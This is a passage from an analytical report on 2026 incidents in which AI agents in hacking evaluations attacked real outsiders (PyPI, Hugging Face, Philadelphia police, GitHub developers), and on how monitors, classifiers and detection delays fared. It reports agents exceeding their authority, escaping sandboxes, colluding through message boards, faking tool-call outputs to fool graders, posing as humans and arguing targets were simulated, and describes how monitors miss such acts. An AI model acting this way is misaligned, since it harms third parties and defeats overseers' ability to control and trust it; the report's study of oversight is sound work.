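In a third experiment, researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. If a supervisor had asked the agent at action 80, it would probably have warned them, but by the time the package was ready, it would have said that everything was simulated.

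The wording of a question also affects the answer. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, although it knew its target was a real company. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that it had no permission.

The September experiments also weakened an encouraging finding from July. Anthropic had welcomed the research model's decision to stop once it realised its target was real. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision may have been due to chance, although a model with many chances to stop could still be likely to eventually stop.

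Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activations with a tool that translates them into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation contained signs that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, partly because the tool can make things up.

### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents to find out which monitors would have caught them. It did not include the January incident. The percentages below are shares of the agent's actions or turns that each monitor flagged or blocked.

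| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, shown actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with written reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, after the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor, without written reasoning | About 50% | Not given | No flags |

Anthropic's cyber classifiers are meant to stop customers from using Claude to attack others. The version that protects Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But it would have ended each session within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. So it would presumably stop any similar test, including the many in which the model attacks only its assigned target. Even when Anthropic scored the actions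 alone, the classifiers flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, so they could not identify when authorised hacking became an attack on an outsider.

Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that checks each proposed action before it runs. When auto mode denies an action, the agent is given the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have prevented harm in the Opus 4.7 incident and would probably have stopped Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. Auto mode would have blocked few of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like ordinary moves in a capture-the-flag exercise, which its instructions allow. Anthropic uses neither auto mode nor the hacking classifiers in its cybersecurity tests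 because they flag too much.

The offline monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch sabotage, but also relies on it to catch unusually reckless behaviour. A flag rate of 1% would mean about 19 flags across Mythos 5's 1,881 actions, but Anthropic still counts the incident as a probable miss. The model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the prompts, tool calls and results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised real systems far more often when shown the tool results without the context of the run.

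Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help, however. The monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the tool calls and results, it flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not make clear that the model had harmed anyone. A monitor that read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would probably have caught both incidents, though it would use more computing and might raise more false alarms.

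Anthropic also reports that its new live blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but gives no detection rate. It built the monitors after the July discovery, knowing what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. The assessment gives no false positive rates for any of the monitors, which makes it hard to judge how well they would work in daily use.

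If an offline monitor had flagged the Mythos 5 run soon after it ended, Anthropic would have found the harm within hours instead of weeks or months. But by then the package would already have spread to 15 systems, and the model would have entered the security company's database.

### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

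The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Unlike in the July incidents, the model was meant to use real websites. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

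The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the website contained no description of the perpetrator. A monitor that compared the tip with the page could have detected the invented description, but a rule that checked only for logins, purchases and new accounts would not have flagged the tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. This limited the harm, but it also removed a chance for the police to notice the problem and complain.

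Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). This was 72 days after the model submitted it and 11 days before Anthropic published its report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes criticism of the company for taking two months to report it. If these dates are right, though, Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time.

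The same was true of the earlier incidents, as the dates show:

| Event | Date of harm | Anthropic found it | Time to find | Made public | Time from finding to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August | 6–8 months | 9 September | 9–39 days |
| Three incidents in the July report | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to 16 weeks | 30 July | 6 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 October | 11 days |

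A rule requiring faster disclosure would have shortened only the last of these intervals. It could still have helped the people affected, for example by letting a company replace stolen passwords a few days sooner, but the passwords had already been exposed for much longer.

The false tip was already in Anthropic's logs when the company published the results of its 481-million-transcript scan. The scan covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking, but may not have included this one. If it did, the first stage would have done little to single out the run, because web addresses are normal in a test on live websites. The second stage might also have missed the false tip, because the search was for incidents as serious as break-ins.

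*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

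## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: early signs seen but not acted on

In July 2026, a disclosure about a break-in at Hugging Face ten days earlier led Anthropic to search its transcripts. Nobody at Anthropic had read the records of its own incidents when they happened. At OpenAI, an internal team had noticed agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in, and security staff had investigated two alerts about them.

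The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards switched off, as Anthropic does in its hacking tests, and gave the agents sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents could get software packages only through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they used Artifactory to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

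Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

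The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. All times are in UTC. The METR investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what comes from the company itself.

| Date | Event | What was visible, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | The note and the agent's reasoning, in OpenAI's records; OpenAI mentions no reader |
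| 26 May | Agents get around the block on internet access | Messages between agents and disallowed internet access, to an internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep (a scan for services that respond) | The sweep, the message board and the test behind them, to on-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic knocks out Artifactory, and OpenAI opens a security incident | An unauthorised administrator account and other changes, to OpenAI's responders |
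| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | A rebuilt Artifactory without the old messages, to OpenAI's responders |
| 8–10 July | Agents get back online, start a new message board and share Hugging Face credentials | Messages and reasoning, in OpenAI's records; no monitor reads the reasoning |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Signs of an intrusion, to Hugging Face; the agents' reasoning, in OpenAI's unread records |
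| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An attack by AI agents of unknown origin, to the public |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert | Unusual activity by Artifactory accounts, to OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alert with the break-in | Matching credentials and a server name, to both companies |

### Warnings before the break-in

The agent that wrote the first note was in a training run, and its task depended on a protein database file it couldn't reach. It doubted that a note would help. The next day, other agents began finding notes and leaving their own, and one agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the same file.

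By 26 May, agents were using tips from the message board to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around the same time, but OpenAI has not explained whom the team told or why nobody stopped the activity. The research model that later led the attack trained while agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. An earlier response might therefore have changed how the model behaved, as well as closing a gap in the network.

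The port sweep on 27 June came the day after agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. Staff who investigated the sweep traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The staff let the run continue, and OpenAI does not say why. A port sweep is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, so they may have seen it as part of the exercise. Anthropic's hacking classifiers had similar trouble telling authorised hacking from an attack on outsiders.

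The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found the unauthorised account, took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. They also told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had exploited. The response dealt competently with the compromised server but did little about the agents. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier.

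Tests resumed on 7 July, and by six minutes after midnight agents were back on the internet, having found another way through Artifactory. Later that day they started a new message board, using folder names to hold their messages.

OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role on 21 July. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention these earlier warnings. Five weeks later, OpenAI described the warnings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and conceded that some should have triggered an earlier response.

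### What the agents wrote

The agents did little to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. On 10 July, an agent that had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials called them a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH". The next day, another wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". It added that this was arguably unauthorised, but that it still had to reach its goal.

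OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it did not monitor the reasoning in these evaluations.

A monitor could have spotted the misbehavior more easily here than with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had concluded that its targets were simulated. The METR investigators found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

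Some agents hesitated. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A live monitor could also have flagged the hesitation, but six minutes would have given a person little time to read the alert and intervene.

A few agents refused to take part. One described the activity as "clearly unethical" and another as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Refusals like these could make good alerts, because an agent that refuses often describes what the others are doing wrong. But the METR investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, and none in which it tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw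 no way to report and did not look for one.

A monitor could also have detected some signs without interpreting any reasoning. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 19 July, Artifactory's cache contained about 1.2 million entries whose names began with "zz", the prefix agents used for their messages and pieces of files. In an initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the other 18.8 million entries looked like ordinary use of the service. A simple limit on how many folders a test could create might have raised an alert on 8 July.

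### Faked tool calls

The agents' tool calls were less trustworthy than their reasoning. Many agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check that they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents worked hard to defeat the one they expected. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, or to replace a command's real output. The METR investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

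This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, which claims that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The METR investigators, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The monitors may read a different log, but neither report explains the difference.

All the fakes the METR investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The investigators could have missed subtler fakes. Still, the agents did not seem inclined to change their written reasoning. A monitor that read only tool calls would have been easier to fool than one that also read the reasoning. Anthropic found the opposite when it replayed the Mythos 5 run.

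Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as diagnostics. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A monitor with the same weakness could read an openly stated plan and still understate the danger.

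### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face could not read the agents' reasoning, but it was monitoring its own systems, where several signals together revealed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in security signals.

It is unclear when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the agents first got data from its servers. But Hugging Face wrote in its statement on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Both accounts could be right if the software raised a signal on Saturday and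 staff began investigating it on Monday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

By either account, Hugging Face detected the attack within about two days, although it had much less evidence than OpenAI. Similarly, PyPI had caught Mythos 5's package before Anthropic did.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The hosted models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it would have expected to take days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the final count by day:

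| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, so detecting the attack even one day late would have meant missing its busiest part. Another 28% took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained any data from Hugging Face's servers.

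The attack had slowed before Hugging Face ended it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the METR investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think something outside the agents' control shut them down, but couldn't establish what. OpenAI had not yet detected the attack, so the shutdown was probably luck.

### How the companies made the connection

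Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came after agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03, a security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The alert was not directly related to Hugging Face, and if the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its part in the break-in there.

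On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was when OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face also reported finding the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

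Each company therefore had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, and OpenAI had transcripts in which agents named Hugging Face as their target. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it noticed the name before its disclosure, it could have asked OpenAI directly, and the companies might have made the connection several days sooner.

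The delay also led to more damage. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. After the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

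### Where the time went

The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's first alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, a detection delay of eight days, seven hours and 25 minutes. Hugging Face had stopped the break-in six days before that alert.

The eight-day delay covers only the break-in. If harm begins when an agent exceeds its authority, it had begun by 13 May, when an agent used a stranger's credential. The first flag that led OpenAI to take firm action came 53 days later, on 5 July, and OpenAI was responding to the damaged server, not to the use of the credential.

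The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first recorded message between agents. The table shows which of the four causes of delay from section 1 best fits each interval: not recorded, not read in time, not recognised or not acted on.

| Interval | Days | Cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | 14 | Not read | Notes and reasoning stayed in the records |
| 26 May–27 June | 32 | Not acted on | An internal team saw the activity, but it continued |
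| 27 June–5 July | 8 | Not acted on | On-call staff found the source of the alert and let the run continue |
| 5–8 July | 3 | Not recognised | Responders repaired Artifactory without understanding the agents' cooperation |
| 8–11 July | 3 | Not read | No monitor read the reasoning as agents prepared the attack |
| 11–16 July | 5 | Not read | No monitor read the reasoning during the attack or just after it |
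| 16–19 July | 3 | Not recognised | OpenAI knew about the attack but did not connect it with its own tests |

By this count, OpenAI lost 40 days because nobody acted on a warning, 22 because nobody read the records and 6 because staff did not recognise what they were seeing. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the on-call staff on 27 June understood what the agents were doing but perhaps not why it was dangerous, so those eight days could instead count as a failure of recognition.

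The transcripts were complete enough for investigators to reconstruct the attack afterwards, so missing records did not cause any of the delay. Most of the 68 days passed after people at OpenAI had seen some of the activity, so a faster monitor alone would not have been enough.

### Replaying OpenAI's monitors

After the incident, OpenAI estimated that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. If it had come when agents got back online on 8 July, the team could have had as much as three days' warning of the break-in.

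This estimate may be too favourable. When OpenAI reviewed its old transcripts, it used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's recall for the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor in the estimate also had these improvements. If it did, the estimate is weaker evidence about the next incident, as with Anthropic's new blocking monitors. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate.

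But so many agents were involved that the monitor did not need high recall. By about the morning of 9 July, 76 agents had posted on the main message board. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of flagging each agent would have had a 98% chance of flagging at least one. The real chances would not be independent, because a monitor that misread one agent's reasoning would probably misread similar reasoning from the others. Even so, this incident would have been much easier to find than the few harmful runs among Anthropic's tests.

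OpenAI also tried out other safeguards that it uses in its products:

- *Auto-review*, in which a second model checks certain tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 100 times.
- OpenAI's hacking safeguards would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe.

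The auto-review result is the most relevant to detection, but OpenAI describes it as preliminary and does not report the number of runs or the false alarm rate. The hacking safeguards, like Anthropic's, would presumably also flag legitimate attempts at the test.

OpenAI could also have looked for risk before a run started. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The first note in May and Anthropic's January break-in also came from agents that couldn't complete their tasks. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to use the board. OpenAI could have watched long runs on unsolved tasks more closely, or ended them sooner.

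### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also set two time limits for responding to alerts:

1. When a monitor finds concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

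The second limit is a new rule that a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show that it is a false positive. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The port sweep was real, so the new rule would have led to a pause, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is still developing the criteria for severity, which are to cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries.

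On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI had applied the 30-minute rule to this alert, it would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. However, the alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule mainly in connection with its reasoning monitors.

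Staff would have had less time to stop the break-in itself. On 11 July, an agent prepared the file it used against Hugging Face at 03:12 and obtained the first data at 04:38, 86 minutes later. If a monitor had flagged the preparation immediately, and staff had taken the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for the decision, they would have had 26 minutes to spare. An alert at 04:35, when the agent uploaded the file, would have come too late to protect that data. It could still have limited the damage, because the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07.

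A pause also depends on someone who answers the alert and can stop the right runs. After the July alert, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the known work involving the research model and related models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It is now building tools to halt all runs of a particular model or test at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

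## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests: an alert on outgoing data

OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents after its alert on 19 July. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, received an alert about its own agents and stopped them all within about an hour. By then, agents had been acting outside their task for between two and three and a half days.

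### The test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. They therefore had no need to escape from a sandbox, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from one. AISI also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their own hacking tests.

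AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the public internet for terms from the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two real software developers with no connection to the test. It wrongly concluded that infecting their open-source project would get it into the simulated network. It hid malware behind a bug fix and submitted this as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer has to approve. It then endorsed the change from a second fake account, emailed the developers under invented names, and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a comment that isn't visible on the webpage.

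A mistake in the prompt may have contributed. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt barred agents from the machine they were meant to attack first, so the task seemed to have no legitimate solution. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had also caused trouble when given tasks that seemed impossible. But AISI notes that some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

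AISI knows of no resulting real-world harm, and repeated this in October (AISI, 2026). However, Gooding reports that the agents' code ran in at least 53 containers (isolated environments) operated by GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and briefly gave an agent control of a container belonging to a member of the public. The isolation held in both cases.

### How long the agents went unnoticed

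| Time | Event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Unsanctioned actions begin | AISI, in traces that nobody was reading |
| During the 34.5-hour run | Mythos 5 opens the malicious pull request | Anyone looking at the project on GitHub |
| Later in that run | A GitHub user publicly warns that it contains malware | The maintainer, other GitHub users and the agent |
| 28 July, morning | Monitoring flags data leaving a test machine through Tor | AISI's security team |
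| Minutes later | Staff start reading the agent's activity and find the pull request | The team running the test |
| Within an hour of the alert | AISI ends all runs and isolates the machines | AISI |

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the dates of the behaviour but not the time of the first action, so the detection delay can only be estimated at 48 to 84 hours. AISI then took an hour to respond, which was 1% or 2% of the time from first action to containment. The detection delay was still much shorter than the eight days at OpenAI or the months at Anthropic.

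If the alert came while the 34.5-hour run was still going, that run can't have begun before the early afternoon of 26 July, and the actions on 25 July must have come from other runs. The alert led staff to one machine. To find the rest, they had to search all 122 runs (212,840 messages) using automated scanning and expert review.

A routine check of finished traces might have found the problem sooner. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, so a random sample of ten would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents, which were much rarer.

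### Why Tor stood out

The Tor network hides where traffic comes from by passing it through a chain of volunteers' computers. Mythos 5 used it to get around GitHub's restrictions. According to Risky Bulletin, AISI found the traffic suspicious because the agents already had legitimate internet access and no obvious reason to disguise their traffic.

This made Tor a good trigger for an alert, since few harmless runs would use it. But if GitHub had let the agent create accounts over its ordinary connection, the agent would have had less reason to use Tor, and AISI's security team might have seen nothing unusual.

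The alert could perhaps have come earlier. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent used Tor to create fake GitHub accounts and then submitted the pull request. If that order is right, an automatic block on Tor would have taken effect before the malware was public. The agent might have got around the block, since it also used other proxy services, but repeated attempts to do so would have been another warning sign.

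In this test, AISI had no monitor that could block individual actions. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic afterwards, and staff then had to work out what the agent had been doing.

### The student and the maintainer

The malware failed because people outside AISI examined it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on Reuters, credits Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, with warning the project's maintainer. The agent responded by altering the code and claiming the malicious part was left over from private testing. It used its second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe.

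Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated container, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request.

Demir's warning came during the 34.5-hour run, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent then had time to rewrite its code and stage an endorsement, so Demir probably recognised the malware before AISI knew that anything was wrong. In a separate run, GitHub suspended an agent's account and the agent appealed while posing as a human, so it was still running when GitHub acted.

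As in the PyPI and Hugging Face cases, outsiders probably noticed first. But Demir and GitHub could not pass their warnings to AISI, because nothing about the fake accounts suggested that AISI was involved. Not every project would have had someone like Demir, either. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What network traffic can and cannot reveal

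Most internet traffic is encrypted. A monitor on the network can usually see which service a machine contacts, when, and how much data moves in each direction, but not what the messages contain. The table applies this to what AISI's agents did.

| What the agents did | What outgoing traffic could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Connected through Tor | Contact with Tor's relays and the amount of data sent | The website at the other end |
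| Opened tunnels that made tools on the test machines reachable from the internet | Contact with tunnelling services | What the tools were for |
| Sent files to the developers through a transfer service | Uploads and their size | The false sender and the malware |
| Submitted the pull request and posted fake endorsements | Ordinary connections to GitHub | The text and the false identities |
| Left credentials and instructions for agents in other runs | Several test machines contacting GitHub | That the agents were cooperating |
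| Got code to run in GitHub's containers | Ordinary connections to GitHub | The code running on GitHub's machines |

The only alert AISI describes is the one about Tor, but an alert on tunnelling would also have been useful. iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of tunnelling and internet-naming services, and that four Mythos 5 runs also opened tunnels. These five runs are half of those in which AISI found unsanctioned actions. A rule that flagged any contact with such services could have covered all five without using the agents' reasoning.

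The fake endorsement is much harder to detect from outgoing data. It was a short comment sent to a website the agents were allowed to use, so neither its destination nor its size would have been suspicious. AISI could have read the comment by routing the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, but the text looked harmless. It was deceptive because the same agent controlled both accounts. The trace showed this, and a summary of the agent's reasoning described a plan to wait a few minutes before posting so the comment would seem independent.

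Restricting the agents to a list of approved websites would have stopped the Tor connections and the tunnels, but not the pull request if GitHub was on the list. Testers have good reason to include GitHub in a hacking test, because it hosts many tools. AISI could instead have copied the tools to its own server. That removes the need for a live connection, but the server then needs protection too, as OpenAI learned with Artifactory.

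### Signs already in the traces

One warning in the traces was easy to interpret. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to continue. It wrote that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, account compromise or evading security measures. The summary then resumed and the run continued.

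A simple search for refusals in the reasoning summaries could have flagged this passage. Some alerts would be false alarms, since a summariser may also refuse to summarise hacking that the test allows. But a refusal that mentions social engineering would have been worth checking in a test with no human targets.

Later experiments suggest that monitors should not wait for an agent to acknowledge harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the most serious incident in a simulation with several models. Of the reruns in which a model continued the attack, 11% to 57% contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A monitor that looked only for such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacking runs.

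The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often eight models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. All eight often investigated outsiders, so an alert triggered by investigation would come early but would usually be false for most of the models. Creating a fake identity is a better trigger because it has effects outside the test, serves little purpose in an ordinary hacking challenge and typically comes before the malicious code.

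These rates may not carry over to real tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), which could partly explain their low rates.

### Whether the agent knew

In August, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The traces contained mixed evidence. In one passage that iTnews quotes, Mythos 5 judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

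Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this by editing the summary that the agent's software had written to shorten the agent's history. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Then they either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue the task with simulated tool results.

With about four additions, the model, when asked, described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But it still continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

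When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, as Anthropic did in its own incidents, but caution that they had to rely heavily on what the models wrote.

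A monitor could use the gap between an agent's answers and its behaviour. Software could pause the agent before it contacts a stranger and prompt it to say whether the action would affect a real person. This check would have to come early in the task, because Mythos 5's answers got worse as the task went on, as they had in Anthropic's experiment.

### Changes and outside review

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

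- *Internet access.* AISI has tightened its network controls, and staff now have to justify giving agents access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.
- *Monitoring.* AISI now monitors evaluations as they run. In August it had said that the new monitoring would be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
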